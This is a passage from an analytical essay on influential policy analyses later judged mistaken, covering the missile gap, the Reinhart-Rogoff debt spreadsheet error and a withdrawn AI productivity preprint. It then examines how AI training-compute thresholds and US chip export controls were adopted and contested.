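Tracing can still provide evidence of quality if it reveals how the adopters made their choice. If the lawyers had tested the report's definition on fifty past incidents before using it, their decision would be some evidence that the definition was sound, because a bad one would probably have failed the test. Their decision would not be evidence of this if they used the definition only because they had a deadline to meet and no alternative at hand.

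## Influential policy analyses later judged mistaken

Governments have sometimes relied heavily on analyses that turned out to be wrong. Three cases are unusually well documented because satellite photographs, a shared spreadsheet and a university inquiry later exposed the mistakes.

### The missile gap

In April 1957 the US National Security Council authorised a study of how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. More than ninety people took part, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* lists the president of the Brookings Institution and scientists from Bell Telephone Laboratories among the study's leaders. The group delivered its report on 7 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It became known as the Gaither report, after the group's first chairman.

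The Security Resources Panel (1957) became most worried about the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force meant to deter an attack on the United States. It warned that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1959, and that the bombers would then be almost completely vulnerable. It proposed raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, dispersing the bombers, keeping more of them ready for take-off, and building fallout shelters across the country. The military measures would cost $19 billion over five years and protecting civilians another $25 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

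The panel took its figures for Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies. It admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do, but did so in a passage urging better intelligence, well after the warning.

In December 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the missile gap for the CIA in 1968, considered this the greatest overestimate of the period. His papers are in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

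In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier mistake. Air Force analysts had predicted that the Soviets would build about 500 long-range bombers, partly because American targeting studies suggested they would need that many. CIA economists then worked out from the bombers' tail numbers that the factory was producing them in batches of five, while the forecast required batches of ten. After Sputnik, analysts kept their broader assessment by deciding that the Soviets had switched from bombers to missiles, and according to Kaplan they also kept the figure of 500.

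By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast and begun to count launchers, because a missile cannot be fired without one. The table compares that forecast with the numbers the CIA later established, taken from a declassified history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in the same collection. The last column gives the agencies' revised view in September 1961.

| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers | Revised estimate, September 1961 |
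|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | – |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 10–25 (for September) |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | – |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 75–125 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The main reason was that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely. That missile was reliable but enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. Analysts also assumed that the Soviets wanted enough missiles to threaten the American bombers, so a small force made little sense to them. When analysts found no missile bases, they concluded they had not yet looked in the right places.

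### The gap in the 1960 election

The Democrats used the forecasts against Eisenhower's Republican administration. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, told the Senate in August 1958 that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964 (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). As a presidential candidate two years later, he said that "the missile lag looms larger and larger ahead". In another campaign speech, he quoted Robert Sprague's testimony that the inadequate military programme endangered the nation's survival. Sprague had taken over from Gaither as the panel's director, so his testimony was not independent support for the Gaither report.

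It is unclear how far Kennedy believed this. He received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, and Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that a historian compare his speeches before and after it. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* transcribes a later recording in which his defence secretary calls the missile gap a myth and Kennedy jokes that he helped spread it.

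Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the predicted Soviet bombers, and the answer made him doubt the missile predictions too. *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles, 1960-1962* recounts that in his last State of the Union address, in January 1961, he said the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction like the bomber gap. But he could not reveal his best evidence, which came from secret flights over the Soviet Union.

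The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told his British and American contacts that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the agencies had enough coverage to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force dissented, putting the number for mid-1961 at about 50.

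### Whether anyone could have known

Evidence against the forecast appeared well before the satellite photographs. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but the count was only 25. In April 1960 a working group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The CIA's Roland Inlow estimated that a programme on the forecast scale would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of them.

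Army and Navy intelligence had the same data but forecast far fewer missiles, about 50 by mid-1961. That was still far too high, but it was closer than anyone else's forecast. Kaplan explains that few people at the CIA or the Air Force took it seriously, partly because a small Soviet force would have left more of the defence budget for the Army and Navy. That was a fair reason for suspicion, but it applied equally to the Air Force, whose case for more bombers and missiles depended on a large Soviet force.

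U-2 flights had missed large areas where Soviet missiles might have been, and Khrushchev was boasting of mass production in order to mislead. A careful analyst in 1960 could have said that the Soviets might have almost no ICBMs or a hundred, but the evidence did not support confidence in the higher figure. In a draft note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had no choice because the threat was so serious.

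Readers with less access to the evidence were even less able to judge it. Until early 1960, the official forecasts described what the Soviets could build, and critics compared those forecasts with what the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls this a comparison of "apples and oranges". It adds that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

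Both the policy and the report's reputation survived the discovery of the error. Kennedy supported the new Minuteman missile after his election, as the National Park Service notes in its history of the programme, and the United States later deployed a thousand of them. Some of the Gaither panel's advice had never depended on the number of Soviet missiles. For instance, keeping bombers ready for take-off also protected them against the bombers the Soviet Union already had. Fifteen years after the agencies abandoned their forecast, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) wrote that few documents had influenced American strategic thinking as much as the report.

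### Growth in a time of debt

In January 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper called "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted the post-war years of 20 advanced economies into four groups by government debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). On average, the economies grew by about 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP, and shrank by 0.1% a year in the group above 90%. Many readers concluded that a country whose debt passed 90% of GDP would stop growing.

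"Growth in a Time of Debt" appeared when governments were deciding how quickly to cut the deficits left by the financial crisis. Robert Pollin, writing in LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, names three prominent politicians who cited it: George Osborne, the British chancellor; Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official; and Paul Ryan, an American congressman. He also quotes the economist Paul Krugman's view that the paper may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper. Pollin helped to discredit the paper and so has some reason to stress its importance, but few people dispute that it was widely used.

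Other researchers tried to reproduce the result and failed. Then Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked the authors for their spreadsheet, and they sent it to him. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, reported that average growth above 90% was really 2.2%. They found three main faults:

- **A spreadsheet error.** A formula stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
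- **Excluded data.** The averages omitted some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debts.
- **Weighting.** Reinhart and Rogoff took an average for each country and then averaged the countries. A country with one year above 90% therefore counted as much as a country with 19.

The table shows the effect of each fault on the average for debt above 90%, as Herndon and colleagues calculated it.

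| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded data only | 1.9% |
| Weighting by country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded data and weighting by country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying mistake (as published) | −0.1% |

Each fault alone lowers the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the error comes from the excluded data and the weighting together, and most of that comes from New Zealand. New Zealand had five years with debt above 90%, and its economy grew by an average of 2.6% a year across them. The exclusions left only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. After the spreadsheet error, seven countries remained in the group, so this one year made up a seventh of the result and counted as much as 19 years of British data. Replacing 2.6% with −7.6% for one country in seven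 lowers the average by about 1.5 percentage points.

The spreadsheet error became famous because it was embarrassing and easy to explain, but the weighting is harder to judge. Giving each country equal weight has some justification, since 19 consecutive years in Britain are not 19 independent tests of the effects of debt. But it is hard to defend when one bad year represents a whole country.

### The reply and what remains

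Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but, according to Babones in *Exploding the Debt Threshold Myth*, maintained that their mistakes made little difference to their overall conclusion. The New Statesman reported that they also pointed out they had written of "association" and not "causality". The dispute continued into 2014, when Pollin defended the re-analysis against its critics in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication of Reinhart and Rogoff*.

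"Growth in a Time of Debt" correctly reported an association between very high public debt and slower growth. In the corrected figures, growth averages 4.2% in the group of countries with the least debt, 3.1% and 3.2% in the two middle groups, and 2.2% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. But the paper had been useful to politicians because it reported a sudden collapse in growth at 90%, and in the corrected figures average growth above that level is slower but still positive.

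The figures also cannot show that debt slows growth, because slow growth could be causing the high debt. When an economy does badly, tax revenue falls and debt rises as a share of GDP. A finance minister could have understood this objection without the spreadsheet, and the Economic Policy Institute's *The Reinhart and Rogoff magical 90 percent threshold loses its magic?* points out that the institute's own economists had made it before the re-analysis.

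Another clue was in the paper's own summary, where the median growth rate above 90% was about one point lower but the average was several points lower. A gap like that usually means that a few extreme values are pulling the average down. Readers needed the spreadsheet to learn that one of them was a single year in New Zealand, but a cautious adviser could have quoted the median and avoided most of the later embarrassment.

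The correction seems to have had little effect on policy. In June 2013, two months after the re-analysis appeared, Osborne announced another round of spending cuts. The paper may not have been the reason for the cuts. David Cameron, who became prime minister in 2010, had promised an "age of austerity" in April 2009, nine months before the paper came out. At least in Britain, politicians' use of the paper may have been mainly symbolic.

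### Artificial intelligence and new materials

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the withdrawn preprint on AI and productivity mentioned earlier, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described an experiment at a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists looking for new materials. With the tool, the scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes.

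Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, cited it in a report on 27 March 2025, and the European Central Bank cited it on 1 April, according to the list of documents in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. On 16 May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" or in the origin of the data. MIT did not disclose what its inquiry had found because of student privacy law.

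A blog post from the same day, *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), argues that the data were probably invented and lists the warning signs. Very few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and it would be odd for one of them to spread its staff so evenly across fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials. It would be odder still for the company to run a large experiment on its staff and then give the results to one first-year student. Almost every measure in the paper showed a clear effect, which is rare in a study of a real workplace. The paper also used a single score to compare the novelty of very different materials, and the blogger, who has a background in materials science, thinks such a score would make little sense.

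Most of these signs were visible from the start, but only to the right reader. The economists who admired the statistics were not experts on crystal structures. The blogger had not opened the paper when it came out, because it seemed unsurprising that AI would make researchers more productive. This is a weakness of the truth test that Weiss and Bucuvalas found among officials, who trusted research more when it matched their expectations. An economist who commented on the post remembered noticing at the time that the company had too many researchers and that the paper was too much work for one person, but neither doubt had seemed important enough to pursue.

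Journal review might not have helped. Toner-Rodgers said on his website that a leading economics journal had invited him to revise the paper, and the blogger suspects the paper would have been published if it had attracted less attention.

This case involved less uptake than the other two. The Research Service and the central bank cited the paper, but neither is known to have changed a policy because of it. A discredited study gives no evidence either way about whether AI speeds up the discovery of materials, so the finding could still be right, and anyone who changed their mind because of the paper should return to their earlier view.

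### A study of bomber bases

Some influential work has also turned out well. In the early 1950s the US Air Force asked RAND where to base its bombers. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared the options for the force planned for 1956 to 1961 in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target but made the bombers easier to destroy on the ground. The team calculated how distance affected the cost of refuelling and supply, the number of bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down, and the number lost at their bases. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly to refuel them. The Air Force adopted the main idea, and writers on policy analysis often present the study as a model.

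No war ever tested the recommendation, so its reputation rests on the quality of the reasoning. Much of that reasoning relied on facts the Air Force could check, such as distances and fuel costs. Wohlstetter and Hoffman also knew that their advice would hold only for a limited time. In a separate paper from the same year, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), they warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against ballistic missiles.

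Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, later took up the missile problem. In his 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror", he argued that a surprise attack might destroy so many American bombers that the country could not strike back. He said that counting each side's missiles was beside the point, but Kaplan replies that the argument still relied on the same pessimistic estimates of Soviet strength.

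RAND's analysts tried to allow for error in those estimates. The official forecast they had was 500 missiles, so they also tested their conclusions with 250 and 150, which they considered more than cautious. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. The CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, and RAND received figures only from the Air Force, whose numbers were among the highest.

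The basing study and the article had the same lead author, used similar methods, and were both very influential, but he had different information available for each. Someone who knew only how widely decision-makers had taken up each work could not have told which rested on better evidence. The article was only partly mistaken, because its central principle, that a deterrent must be able to survive a first strike, does not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had in 1961.

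### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of influential analyses that proved wrong cannot show how often influential work fails, because it leaves out the influential work that was right. If governments relied on 300 major analyses over the period, three famous failures could be the only ones, for a failure rate of 1%, or the best known of 150, for a rate of 50%. Adding the basing study does not help estimate the rate, because it was chosen for its good reputation.

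Errors in famous analyses are also easier to find than errors in obscure ones. Suppose there are 100 influential analyses and 900 that nobody used, and that a fifth of each group contain a serious error. If other researchers recheck half of the influential ones but only 2% of the rest, they will find about ten errors in the first group and four in the second. Most of the known failures would then be influential, even though both groups had the same error rate. Retracted papers raise the same problem. In the debt case, people wanted to reproduce the paper largely because it was famous.

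Some mistakes are also much easier to prove than others. Analysts could count launchers in satellite photographs, and a student could check a spreadsheet formula. If a government follows bad advice about how to slow down an AI race, there may never be comparable evidence that the advice was wrong. A list of proven errors will therefore contain far more wrong numbers than wrong recommendations, even if bad recommendations are more common.

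To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose analyses for their influence before checking whether they were right. The Joint Committee on Defense Production unintentionally created a very small sample of this kind when it grouped the Gaither report with three other documents it considered influential: George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, the 1950 policy paper NSC 68, which called for rapid rearmament, and "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Selection by influence makes this list fairer in that respect than a list of failures. But it has only four entries, and historians still disagree about whether NSC 68 exaggerated the Soviet threat, so the failure rate would depend on who judged the documents.

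## AI governance ideas adopted quickly and then contested

Regulating AI models by the computation used to train them and ending sales of the best US AI chips to China both went from ideas in research papers to binding rules within about three years. Well-informed people still disagree about whether either policy is right, and nothing has settled these questions the way satellite photographs eventually settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

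### The case for counting operations

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so the number of operations measures how much work went into the training. Training-compute thresholds use this total to trigger duties such as reporting or safety tests. The total is easy to mistake for a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story, made this mistake when it described the first American threshold as a number of operations per second.

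*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, makes the case for such thresholds. As models are trained with more computation, their errors fall fairly predictably, and they also gain abilities, sometimes abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, for example, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. A compute threshold lets regulators require close scrutiny of a large model even when they cannot predict what it will be able to do.

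Training compute also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider's billing records can help confirm it afterwards. Because so much computation is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists, testers have no standard method, and a test cannot prove that an ability is absent.

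By 2023 several researchers and AI companies supported some version of the idea. That July, a group led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, with co-authors at several AI companies, published an early argument for regulating the most capable models. Some proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, just above every model then in use.

### From proposals to law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, test the model and report serious incidents.

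In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A federal bill from 2025, covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

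These measures differ in who can change the threshold, which matters a good deal to the arguments below.

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, if training also cost over $100 million | A new state body | Vetoed in 2024 |
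| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | State legislature | In force |
| Federal bill of 2025 | 10²⁶ | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Introduced |

Federal proposals continued to use 10²⁶ after President Trump revoked the order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft from June 2026 largely copied the state definitions, including 10²⁶, and added a minimum revenue. The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act also used 10²⁶. Developers would have to count later substantial modifications as well as the original training, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

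The role of thresholds in the bills from the end of the year is less clear. Trahan has revised her bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rivals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. It covers who would test models and who could block them, but not how each bill defines a covered model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold.

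At least one proposal has replaced the operations count with a threshold in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. As computing gets cheaper, the number of operations needed to reach a dollar threshold rises automatically.

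### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

A simple approximation gives the training compute of most language models:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

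The table applies this to two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Compared with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ | 3.8 times as much | One third |
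| Compared with the US threshold of 10²⁶ | 38% | 3.3% |

Llama is above the European threshold and below the American one, while DeepSeek-V3 is below both. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model matched or beat Llama on most standard tests, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much a compute estimate depends on the method of counting. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Using the total in the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵, well above the European threshold.

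A threshold that treats two equally capable models differently is a poor measure of capability. It failed as a safety rule only if DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous enough to need the extra duties, which its test scores do not establish. The European Commission can also individually designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of models above it.

### What the count misses

DeepSeek-V3 is part of a general trend towards more efficient training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the computation would. At that rate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 30 months. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Biden signed his order would have needed about 10²⁵ by the spring of 2026.

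Over the same period, the leading developers used far more computation. The amount used to train notable models grew four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so at fourfold growth its successors would have passed the threshold in about 14 months. After a few years, a fixed threshold is therefore too high to catch an efficient model with abilities that once seemed alarming, and too low to single out the leading developers.

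Critics want to move the threshold in opposite directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the work of one group of researchers, who recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill written by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026 because it used 10²⁵. He argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

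A rough calculation supports part of his complaint. Nvidia's H100 chip, a standard choice for training in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, but would find it much harder to raise the $140 million needed for 10²⁶. This shows who would be covered, but whether they should be depends on what their models can do. By the efficiency estimate above, 10²⁵ operations now produce a more capable model than they did in 2023.

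Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between computation and ability. The small model can acquire abilities that took far more computation to develop the first time. Developers covered by the EU Act must count the computation they use to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of this gap, but most of the computation may have gone into training the larger model. Other improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would.

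Some dangerous models use too little training compute to reach a high threshold. Researchers who changed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Biological models can also take very little compute to train, so the executive order set their threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

The newest objection concerns inference, the computation spent when somebody uses a model. A model can perform better without more training if it reasons for longer, or produces many answers and chooses the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU Act, the executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach place no requirements on inference. As an illustration, the paper suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require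 only 10²⁴ in one that does more computation during use. No measurement supports those figures, but if they are even roughly right for some abilities, a developer could build a model with those abilities and stay below every general threshold in force.

The same paper examines possible replacements and finds that they are not ready. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models, 15 rely on technology that companies already run commercially. But none is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself, and people who modify a model can remove controls built into it. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person rechecked only seven and agreed exactly on five.

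### A first filter that somebody has to adjust

Defenders of thresholds concede most of these points. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating the number. Such a filter picks out models for closer examination early and with little effort, and the examination determines whether they are dangerous. Ansari likewise considers thresholds a useful first screen but says they are not enough.

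The experts who advised California's governor before SB 53 took a similar view in 2025. They thought regulators should not use training compute alone, and should be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. They also wanted the measure to fit the rule's purpose. For example, a government worried about misuse could use a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, while one worried about large-scale disruption could count users.

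This defence answers the objection that the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a filter only has to be good enough to decide where to look. But the filter must still catch the dangerous models, and it will keep working only if somebody adjusts it. The European Commission can adjust the threshold, but Ansari still listed it as 10²⁵ in September 2026, more than two years after the EU adopted it. If the computation used by leading developers kept growing fourfold a year, it increased more than twentyfold in that time.

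California's legislators deliberately weakened the provision for updates. To address opponents' concerns, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also excluded models below the compute threshold. Companies have a fair reason to dislike a definition that an official can change, since they cannot plan around it. But the research had recommended a threshold together with a way to revise it, and the threshold was much easier to pass.

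### How much the uptake of thresholds shows

Governments' adoption of thresholds is reasonable evidence that training compute is a workable legal measure. Drafters in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento needed a definition that companies could apply before building a model, and all chose to count the operations used in training. In the paper on hardware, Ansari adds that the executive order showed governments can administer compute-based reporting rules, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rules.

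The adoption of compute thresholds is weak evidence that the chosen numbers are right. The American and European thresholds differ by a factor of ten, though their drafters could read the same research. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written after American and European governments had chosen their numbers, lists how much computation corresponds to dangerous systems as a question for further research.

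The 10²⁶ threshold is easier to explain by its convenience. No known model had passed it in 2023, so the government could announce a rule for the most powerful AI without requiring anything of the models people were already using. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, presented this as an advantage, saying that existing public models had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and would fall outside his bill. That was a sensible argument for exempting them, but the exemption also meant that hardly anyone had an immediate reason to contest the figure.

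Later adoptions add less evidence than their number suggests. Ziosi et al. (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the federal draft of June 2026 followed the state definitions. Legislators have good reason to copy, because a company can then comply with one definition instead of four. But a legislature that copies a threshold for consistency has not checked it, so these laws may together reflect little more than one independent judgement about 10²⁶.

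The revocation of the executive order is also weak evidence. Trump revoked it on taking office along with many of his predecessor's other orders, and he may not have examined any of them. Later federal drafts used the same number, which suggests that the objection was not mainly to the threshold.

*Trust but Verify* lists which companies SB 53 should cover among the decisions California still has to make in implementing the law. The law is also designed to produce evidence by requiring developers to disclose their practices and report incidents. In a few years, regulators could compare the models that caused serious incidents with the models above the threshold. That would test the idea much better than another legislature's decision to adopt it.

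### Chip export controls and the research behind them

Through export controls, the United States tries to limit how much computing power China can get, rather than monitoring companies that have a great deal of it. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The researcher Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, called these rules and their 2023 update the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips.

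The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had done much of the groundwork. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, both then at CSET, argued that China could not build advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They recommended withholding the equipment to keep China dependent on imported chips, which democracies could then deny to particular users and for particular purposes, such as weapons.

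The 2022 rules followed this advice on equipment but went further on chips, cutting off the whole country from the best ones. Officials doubted they could keep chips sold to Chinese companies away from the Chinese armed forces. But the broader ban also gave China a stronger incentive to make its own advanced chips, which worked against the dependence that Khan and Flynn wanted to preserve. Anyone who credits CSET with the controls therefore needs to specify which part.

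The government also described the aim of the controls in more than one way. The Commerce Department stressed surveillance and military uses, including weapons design. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". These aims call for different tests. A strong Chinese chatbot matters a great deal if the controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI in general, but it is not a sign of failure if they were meant to keep the best chips out of weapons laboratories.

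### Loopholes, reversals and smuggling

The original rule also used a threshold, covering a chip only if its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips were both above set levels. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that computed just as fast but had slower links. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more slowly but has very fast memory. That makes it well suited to running models rather than training them, so inference was a weak point of the chip rules as well.

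Later changes both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule extending chip controls to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. It had begun requiring licences for the H20 in April, and said in July that it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

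None of these relaxations followed a new finding that the original analysis was wrong. The commerce secretary connected the July decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. A government that believed the chips would endanger its security would be unlikely to allow their sale in exchange for a share of the revenue, so the terms suggest that it had either changed its mind about the danger or cared more about something else. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who rely on American chips are easier to influence than those who switch to Huawei's. This resembles Khan and Flynn's case for keeping China dependent, though they would have combined the sales with strict controls on equipment and end users.

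People on both sides cite DeepSeek-V3. Opponents of the chip controls point out that a Chinese company built a competitive model despite them. But DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version with slower links that was legal until October 2023. The model is therefore better evidence that the first rule had a loophole than that chip controls cannot work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, so his remark is decent evidence that the controls had some effect.

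The efficiency estimate used earlier gives a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. Suppose the controls leave a Chinese developer with an eighth of the computation its American rival has, and that both can use the same algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the Chinese developer can reach that ability 27 months after its rival, even without any more chips. Distillation, smuggling or Chinese-made chips would all shorten the delay. On these assumptions the controls only delay the Chinese developer, and their value depends on what the United States does in the meantime.

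Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for the chip controls. Ansari explains that they depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments diverted through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting computing power or combining many weaker chips. The rules provide no way to do this. In December 2026 members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, and Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had not known about it. The case supports critics who consider the controls leaky, but supporters can reply that leaks call for better enforcement. Deciding between them would require an estimate of how many chips get through, compared with how many China would have bought legally.

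The original adoption is better evidence for the research's factual claims than for its predictions. Before acting, officials could check Khan and Flynn's claim about who makes the equipment against trade data and with the companies. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls in 2023, which fits the claim that their cooperation was needed, though they did so under American pressure. Officials could not check in 2022 whether a ban would make the United States safer, because that depended on how China would respond.

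CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, also took a senior technology post in the White House in 2021, so the administration's interest was not an entirely independent endorsement of CSET's work. The idea suited the politics of the time as well. Both parties wanted to be tough on China, the Commerce Department could act without a vote in Congress, and much of the immediate cost fell on a few chip and equipment companies. The controls were easy to relax when the White House later wanted a trade deal, because that did not require a vote in Congress either.

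## Adopting a label without its substance

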